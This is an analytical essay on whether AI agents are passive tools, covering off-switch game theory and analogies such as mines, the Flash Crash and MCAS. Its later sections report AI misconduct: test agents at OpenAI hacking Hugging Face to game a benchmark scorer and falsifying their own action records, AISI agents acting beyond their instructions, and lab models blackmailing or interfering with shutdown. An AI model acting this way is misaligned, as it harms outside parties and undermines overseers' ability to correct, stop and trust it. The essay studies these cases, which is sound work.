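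A system does not have to be completely certain for this to happen. Let *p* be the probability it gives to *u* = +10, with −10 otherwise, and suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case. Acting is then worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring 10(*p* − *e*). When *p* is at least a half, so that acting is no worse than shutting down, deferring is better only if

*e* < 1 − *p*

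The system should defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. With *p* = 0.6, it should defer to a human who errs in up to 40 per cent of cases. With *p* = 0.95, it should not defer even to a human who errs in 10 per cent of cases, because acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5.

Later work extends this beyond two possible values. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfect, a system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an overconfident system will be hard to correct, but designers can't simply make a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

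### What the game assumes

The argument for deference assumes that the system aims at the human's good and always chooses the option with the highest expected value. It also assumes that the system makes one proposal and gets one answer, that getting the answer has no downside, and that the human knows everything relevant that the system knows. Her decision must also be the system's only source of new information about what she wants. Critics have relaxed most of these assumptions, and the system's reason to defer often disappears when they do.

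Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's mistake in the system's model of human values removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine has to learn a person's preferences while it helps her; the off-switch game is based on this framework. A related objection is that a system may learn all it can and stop being uncertain, and then have no more reason to listen. This would be harmless if what it had learned were right. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. Such a system would have a reason to let people correct the colour, but not to let them stop it making paperclips.

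Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows as much as the system. In one of their examples, which resembles the clerk's case, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

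| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person cannot tell which code she is approving. With version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses, and with version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is therefore 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing the person, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her interests. Garber and colleagues show that giving her more information can, in some cases, make the assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system of this general type will shut down when it should, but the proof requires, among other conditions, that the system knows what the human has observed and that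 she never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* considers the game when it has more than one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions. In round one, the human rejects the first action and tells the system to shut down. The system learns that the first action was bad, but the second might be good and there are 99 rounds left to try it, so the system stays on. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "stop" solves this problem, because "stop" then means that nothing else is worth trying either. Frequent requests for permission cause another difficulty. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, so a good one will sometimes act without asking.

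In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions whether a system would value the human's answer. Agents that give special weight to the worst case can rationally refuse free information, because it might mislead them. Even for an agent that wants the information, the gain from asking can be very small. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant thinks a hotel's value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like the hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If the assistant misheard her "yes" as "no", or the reverse, a little more than one time in a hundred, it would do better not to ask.

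Neth also notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The off-switch game therefore can't predict how an existing chatbot will behave, which has to be measured. The game does show that a machine can have a reason to resist without fear, malice or a programmed wish to survive, and that the same kind of reasoning can lead it to accept being stopped. The objections also leave room for partial success, because in the multi-round cases the systems that failed to shut down usually paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had rejected.

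### Which properties fail together

The table applies the four tests to six familiar things. The entries for the AI agent are provisional because these systems vary widely.

| | Inert | Goal-less | Predictable | Non-resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmine | No | Yes | How it explodes, but not when or under whom | Usually |
| Thermostat | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
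| Die | Yes | Yes | Only over many throws | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes, until someone starts it | The two criteria disagree | The result, but not the moves | Yes |
| AI agent | Not during a run | The two criteria may disagree | In part | Varies |

A technology can have one of these properties without the others. The landmine and the thermostat are not inert, but neither needs to have a goal. The die is unpredictable but otherwise as passive as the hammer. The chess engine has a goal, at least on the agents-and-devices criterion, because it chooses moves that lead to a win, but it does nothing to stop its owner from unplugging it. Resistance doesn't require a goal either, since armies fit some mines with a device that detonates them when anyone tries to lift them.

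Even so, a system with a goal is more likely to lack the other properties too. If it can choose among many ways to reach an outcome, its maker may be able to foresee the outcome but not the steps. Having a goal also has a more formal connection with resistance. *The shutdown problem* (2024) sets out the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even to their own disadvantage. One response, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), is to require that a system's preferences about what to do and its preferences about being shut down be independent of each other.

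The chess engine probably doesn't have this problem, because it can only make moves on a board and nothing in its calculations represents the plug. An AI agent with access to a command line may be able to stop other programs or change their settings, possibly including the program meant to stop it. A long run without supervision makes the problem worse, because stopping the agent would leave more of its goal unfinished and fewer people are watching who might stop it.

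Customers want AI agents that can work for hours without help and find their own way round obstacles. A company that builds one deliberately gives up inertness and goal-lessness, and some predictability with them. With older technologies, when one policy can't work, another often can. For example, nobody can lock the trigger of a mine that is already in the ground, but engineers can still test mines of that type and work out how to clear them. But the features that make an AI agent hard to control during use can also make it harder to test beforehand and harder to switch off afterwards.

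## Were past technologies as passive as the comparison assumes?

Harari's contrast between AI and the atom bomb depends on the claim that a person made the decisions with nearly every earlier technology, as does Danaher's pairing of each technology with a responsible human. Hammers, printing presses and rifles fit this claim well. But for decades people have also used machines that act with nobody at the controls, and long before that they owned living "tools".

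### Aristotle's living tools

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle's *Politics* divided tools into the lifeless and the living. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the look-out man is a living one. Cornell College's *Aristotle on types of tools* gives the Greek adjectives as *apsychos* (without breath or life) and *empsychos* (with breath or life). Aristotle counted the slave as "a living possession", a tool that ranks above all others.

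Aristotle also saw why an owner would want a slave. Someone has to guide an ordinary tool by hand. If every tool could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", like the statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus in legend, craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. He imagined a shuttle (the part of a loom that carries the thread) weaving and a plectrum playing the lyre, each by itself. A slave was useful partly because he could anticipate what his master wanted and deal with whatever came up.

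None of the four parts of passivity applied to enslaved people. They worked unsupervised, had aims of their own, surprised their owners and resisted them. Thucydides reports that more than twenty thousand slaves, many of them skilled craftsmen, deserted Athens after the Spartans built a fort nearby in 413 BC. Law and violence kept others at work. Aristotle knew of the argument that slavery is unjust because only law, not nature, separates a slave from a free man. His reply, that some people are slaves by nature, served the owners' interests.

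Nobody manufactured these people, so they are not counterexamples to a claim about artifacts. But their case shows that the word "tool" describes how an owner uses something, whether or not it has aims of its own. Calling an AI agent a tool therefore doesn't establish that it is passive.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that slave owners want two contradictory things: a slave intelligent enough to help them and a subservient one. He wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He expected machines to raise the same problem as they improved.

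Many of Wiener's contemporaries were reassured by the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. They inferred that people could always interfere with a machine's operation. Wiener's counterexample was a draughts program that gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and adjusted the weights to fit the record of games already won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had written the rules for learning but had not chosen the strategy.

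Speed makes intervention harder still. An operator may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. An off switch is not enough if nobody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel his body's position. He also described the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it.

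Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He thought the danger was greatest in war, where a machine that had learned from war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. This possibility is also relevant to automated nuclear launch systems.

This warning applies even to machines that resist no one. The bottle factory would have stopped as soon as its owner told it to, but it ran without him towards a badly chosen goal, and he did not foresee the result.

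### Anti-personnel mines

A soldier lays an anti-personnel mine, but the victim sets it off. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans these mines and defines them as "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", according to the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine-action service. The ban therefore covers a Claymore mine fitted with a tripwire, but not one that a soldier fires by remote command.

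An earlier treaty had covered only mines "primarily designed" to explode in this way, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) feared that governments would exploit the word "primarily". The Arms Control Association reports that the United States tried to change the definition at the final talks in Oslo to protect some of its anti-tank weapons, but other states overwhelmingly rejected the change.

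Mines are neither inert nor fully predictable. *Are landmines illegal*, by the Swiss demining foundation FSD, says a main reason for the ban is that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Some mines also have what the Government of Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* calls an anti-handling device, which hinders their removal. But a mine has no goal, so it does not look for another way to reach victims if people fence off the minefield.

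Since no user is present to deter, the convention bans the mines themselves, including their manufacture, storage and transfer, and requires governments to destroy the ones they have. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn since 2025 because of the threat they see from Russia.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, concluded that a single large sale had triggered the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share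 index, and left the job to a program. The program had one rule for how fast to sell:

sales in this minute = 0.09 × all trading in the previous minute

The program sold more only when the market was busy, which seems cautious, but it took no account of price or time. Other firms' programs were buying the contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds, which increased trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. If such resales raised the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program would triple its own sales from 1,800 to 5,400, even with no more real buyers in the market. It sold the whole amount within 20 minutes. In a summary reprinted in the blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators warned that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of liquidity, meaning the ease of selling without moving the price.

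The selling program placed orders without anyone approving each one, so it wasn't inert. Anyone who knew the trading volume could calculate its next sale, but nobody had predicted what it and the other programs would do together. Some of the other programs traded for profit, so they may have had goals, at least by Orseau and colleagues' test. The selling program is harder to describe as having a goal, because it did not change its method when prices collapsed. Human deception may also explain part of the crash. The authorities later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel.

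None of the programs resisted being stopped. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The SEC soon approved similar pauses for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. These circuit breakers partly solve Wiener's problem, because they work even if nobody notices the trouble in time.

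### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

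That sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018. The software pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it with the switches on his control column. Five seconds after he released them, the software pushed the nose down again. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 157.

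MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, acted without a command from the pilots, who couldn't predict it because Boeing had left it out of their manual. But its aim was as simple as a thermostat's, and an engineer who knew the design and the false sensor reading could easily have predicted its behaviour.

It is less obvious whether MCAS resisted the pilots. It was dangerously hard to correct, but it did not resist, because the software did not detect or work around attempts to switch it off. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down. Boeing's engineers disabled this safeguard for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling. A crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed had cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew cut the power too, but they could not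 move the stabiliser by hand and seem to have turned the power back on, after which MCAS acted again.

Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. When the American aviation authority let it fly again in November 2020, it required the software to compare two sensors, to act only when both showed a steep angle and only once each time, and never to push harder than a pilot could counter by pulling on the column.

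### Weapons that select their own targets

A lethal autonomous weapon needs a person to activate it but not to approve each attack. A United Nations expert group on these weapons worked from a draft definition, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know which target the weapon will hit, or when or where.

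These weapons are therefore not inert once activated, and they are only partly predictable. Whether they have goals depends on how they search for targets. The definition does not require them to resist their operators. Operators cannot recall a drone that has lost radio contact, but the drone is not resisting them.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons yet, although the existing laws of war apply to them. States are discussing rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that, under the final text, human control and judgment are needed to comply with international law. Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes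 that weakened the text, and the final version dropped all references to predictability and reliability. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it did not read "control" as requiring constant direct human control of a weapon.

At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the member states agreed to spend two more years working out an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Activists say that armed drones that can strike independently are already in use in a few conflicts, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

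The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its president compared the task with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, according to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026). The mine ban may also be a precedent for how to negotiate such a treaty. Governments negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which requires consensus, after talks there had produced only weaker limits. Some observers now propose doing the same for autonomous weapons.

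### Do these cases refute the historical claim?

Many past technologies were not inert. Mines and trading programs act without a user's decision at the time, and so do more ordinary devices such as thermostats, traffic lights and autopilots. Machines have long worked unattended, so this is not new with AI.

The claim is more accurate for the other properties. None of these machines lacked all four properties of passivity, though the people whom Aristotle called tools did. A mine with an anti-handling device is not inert, resists interference and is not fully predictable, but it has no goal. A homing missile also comes close, since it changes course to follow its target and may dodge attempts to shoot it down, but a person has usually picked the target shortly before.

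A defender of the claim can therefore call these machines exceptions with narrow scope and fixed aims. The selling program could sell only one kind of contract, and MCAS could move only the stabiliser. People had decided in advance what each machine was for, and it could not adopt a new aim while running. In this sense humans remained the agents. Wiener also thought that older machines were far less hazardous because they involved only power and not "a certain degree of thinking", and he warned against applying assumptions based on them to newer ones.

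Technologies with a narrow scope still caused serious harm. MCAS controlled one part of an aircraft, and 346 people died in the two crashes. In the Flash Crash, simple programs had large effects because they reacted to one another. Such cases are rare, but that is a weak reason to ignore them in an argument about AI. On Norton's account, it doesn't matter how many other technologies share the fact of analogy. If the question is how to prevent harm when no user is present, a mine is a better source for the analogy than a hammer, even if hammers are far more common.

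### What rules for the exceptions can teach

The Ottawa Convention shows that a law can apply to a machine based on what triggers it, regardless of what anyone intended. A rule for AI agents could likewise cover any system that can take a certain kind of harmful action without a person's approval, whatever its developer says it is for.

Circuit breakers can stop a machine before anyone understands what has gone wrong, but they need a measurable sign of trouble and a place where someone can halt everything. A stock exchange has both, while an AI agent that works through email, a web browser and a command line may have neither. The repair to MCAS, which limited the software so that the pilot could overpower it, also depended on knowing exactly what the software could move.

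These remedies worked partly because the machines did not adapt to them. When a circuit breaker halted trading in the E-mini, the selling program did not switch to another market, and the repaired MCAS does not try other ways to lower the nose. A system with a goal might find a way around the remedy. If the clerk's company blocked its AI agent from deleting large folders, the agent might free the space by deleting thousands of small files, possibly including the customer records.

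## How far do present AI agents depart from passivity?

Researchers have observed AI agents in ordinary use, in laboratory scenarios, and in tests that unexpectedly reached real organisations. They design the laboratory scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so a high rate there is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. In the tests that reached real organisations, the testers had usually switched off some safeguards first. Records of ordinary use cover far more activity, but they include few situations in which an agent would gain anything by misbehaving.

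### How long agents work between human inputs

The best-known evidence on inertness is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated this horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

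The horizon measures how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so five hours of human work might take an agent about an hour. A user also cannot rely on an agent for every task shorter than its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

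The horizon indicates how much work can follow from a single instruction. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. An agent that does a day of human work in an hour also makes a day's worth of small choices in that time, and the person who started it may see none of them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) times each turn of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic thinks people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, and it contrasts these times with METR's figure of nearly five hours. It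 acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, since METR's figure is the time a human would need for a task.

Claude Code asks for approval before every action unless the user changes the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

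Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, the data come from one company, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

In ordinary use at the start of 2026, most agents were about as passive as an electric kettle, which runs on its own only after someone switches it on. But testers had begun to leave agents running for days.

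### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a piece of data called a flag. Each agent was told it would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also ran with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because OpenAI wanted to find out what the models could do.

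Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

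The seven hundred agents that took part in the attack were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands in total. Most agents never used the board, but most of those that did joined the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began. A test of this kind therefore rarely led an agent into the attack, but agents usually joined once they were in contact with others that were attacking.

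The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They inferred this from the reasoning that the models write out before they act, which may not fully reflect what produced the action. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) notes that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on the benchmark, and took it to mean that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags at the start.

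OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions. In its first account, it said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, thought the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The two motives overlap. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, made these classifications, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them.

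Whichever motive came first, the agents had a goal by the rough test of whether a system finds another route when one is blocked. They judged many of the tasks impossible, so they found the answers by other means, and when they thought a check would reject those answers, they targeted the check. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of descriptions gives the same result. A device that looks up answers would have stopped when it had one, whereas "it wants to pass" predicts what the agents did next, including the days of effort they wasted because they were wrong about the scorer.

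However, the agents' goal differed slightly from the one in their instructions. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third continued the attack but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Such restraint was rare. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

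### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

An engineer who knew these models could have predicted some of this. AI systems have been finding unintended ways to score well, known as reward hacking, for at least a decade. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model. It found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during the run, and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased.

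OpenAI also had direct warnings. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and one OpenAI team noticed such activity late that month. In early July, heavy use by agents caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it did not know what the agents had been saying to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. This weakens the incident as evidence that the agents are unpredictable, since part of the failure was OpenAI's.

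It would have been much harder to forecast that cheating on a test would turn into an attack on another company by hundreds of agents. The scale came from interaction, much as it did in the Flash Crash. Agents divided up the work, shared what they found and adopted one another's goals without much scrutiny. OpenAI suspects that they learned to cooperate during training in which it allowed cooperation, and then continued to cooperate where it had not allowed it.

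### Other agents that exceeded their instructions

Later the same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, found that some of its own test agents had acted against real people and organisations. The agents had been set a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's account, quoted in Cyber Daily, it ran the challenge 122 times across several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent. (The institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), refers to two challenges.) All the attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them.

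Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing how likely the two models are to misbehave would require knowing how many runs each had and how many of those runs included such actions, since a single run could contain several.

AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. It had also not "explicitly told" them what they must not do online, which Out-Law lists among the possible causes. It is therefore unclear whether they knew where to stop, whereas OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about how to do their task and often recognised that they were going beyond it. Even so, AISI exists to anticipate what such models might do, and according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue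 again*, it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. AISI also saw signs of possible deception.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It cited the capabilities of Astra, a model it was then preparing, as a separate reason. Isolation and monitoring can limit harm even when nobody has predicted what an agent will do.

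### Blackmail and shutdown in the laboratory

None of these agents was under threat, so they reveal little about what an agent does when people try to stop it. Most of the evidence on that comes from experiments in 2025.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by having them handle email at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal. In some versions, the emails showed that the company planned to replace the model and included a secret it could use against the person responsible. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents. Instructions not to do these things made them less common but did not eliminate them. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their position or their goal, and they knew of no such case in real use.

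Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler experiment the same year. It gave models a series of basic mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and continued working on the problems, sometimes even when they had been told to allow it.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference disappeared in the models they tested. Palisade later tested more models and found that clearer wordings helped but did not always prevent interference. It also found that models resisted more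 when the prompt suggested that they would never run again.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI objected to the methods of this line of research. They compared it with the attempts, mostly in the 1970s, to teach apes human language, when researchers who badly wanted a result read too much into striking episodes. They found that studies of scheming AI likewise relied on anecdotes, had too few control conditions, and often described outputs in words such as "wants" and "pretends" without a theory to justify them. The DeepMind test is the kind of control they had in mind, since it changed one feature of the prompt and measured the effect. The criticism applies less to the July 2026 incidents, because those involved real targets and nobody had set up the situation to see whether agents would attack.

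The Hugging Face transcripts also contain mixed evidence about resistance. Agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied. All the cases they found were small trials meant to fool the scorer, but falsified records make a system harder to correct whatever the motive.

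Being switched off seems to have mattered much less to these agents. Many of them stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. They do not seem to have known this was coming, so it did not test whether they would have resisted. When Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, some wrote that they would wait for access to return. A number of agents had also deliberately risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result.

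In everyday use, a person can usually interrupt an agent without its cooperation, because the software that runs the model stops calling it. This protects non-resistance as long as the agent can't alter that software.

### An aim of its own, a task taken too far, or a familiar story

One explanation for results like these is that the system has an aim nobody gave it, such as staying in operation. If so, it should resist shutdown even when its instructions clearly give shutdown priority, and even when it has no task left to finish. It should also do its assigned work less well when that serves the aim. Such a system would be neither goal-less nor non-resistant, and it would be hard to predict because its developer would not know its aim. It would be inert only in that somebody still has to start it.

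A system might instead pursue its assigned task too literally, like Russell's machine that resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee. Such a system should misbehave most often when the task is hard or impossible, and should stop misbehaving once the task is done or if the instructions rank stopping above finishing. It has a goal too, but it resists only when doing so serves the task. A user can therefore word the instructions so that the system does not resist and has much of the predictability of a passive tool.

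A model might instead be imitating its training text, which includes many stories about machines that resist being turned off. The email experiment, with its secret and the model's impending replacement, resembles one of these stories, and the model might simply continue the plot. Researchers could test this by keeping the incentives the same and removing the drama, or by training two models that are identical except that one never sees such stories. A model that only imitates could still be goal-less, because if someone blocked its first move, it would try another only if that fit the story. But it would still fail to meet non-resistance if it disabled its off switch, even in imitation of a story.

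The shutdown experiments mostly support the explanation that models follow instructions too literally. In the DeepMind test, clearer instructions removed all interference, which would not be expected if the model had a firm desire to survive. Palisade's remaining cases leave some room for the other two explanations, a survival aim and imitation. The effect of telling a model that it will never run again would be expected under either of these.

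The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. A drive to survive is a poor explanation for agents that volunteered to end their own runs, although many of them thought they had already lost their chance of passing. Imitation may explain some of their vocabulary (one agent asked another to accept "permadeath", a term from video games), but it hardly explains days of technical work that changed direction as results came in. The agents' focus on unsolved tasks fits the view that they took their instructions too literally, but a truly literal agent would have obeyed the rule about how to get the flag, which was part of the task. They acted more as if their goal was a passing score, and OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced similar behaviour suggests that such a goal could have come from training. The goal could be described as the system's own, because nobody asked for it, or as a task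 that OpenAI specified badly through what it rewarded.

Whether the agents wanted anything beyond passing matters more than that choice of words. If they wanted only to pass, truthfully telling them that their flags would be accepted should have ended the attack, but if they also wanted access to other systems for its own sake, they would have continued. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group, and 66 of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour expressed interest in such shared resources. This could have been an instrumental subgoal, an aim adopted because it helps to reach another goal. Agents that gathered the resources only to pass would presumably have dropped them after passing, but those in the attack never learned that they could pass.

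METR wants independent investigators to pursue such questions after every serious incident. The Decoder reports that METR would have them examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation. OpenAI has since deactivated the internal model and closed it to its own researchers, so nobody can rerun the test on it with solvable tasks or an honest description of the scorer. Outside researchers could still run it on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about one in twenty of the agents involved.

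## Must an artifact have a mind to stop being passive?

Some critics object to saying that the agents that broke into Hugging Face "wanted" anything. They argue that a program that produces text one fragment at a time has no wants, so it is a tool like any other. They may be right that it has no wants. But a comparison with knives or guns sometimes depends only on the absence of goal-directed behaviour, and a system could show such behaviour without having a mind.

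### The case that AI systems are not agents

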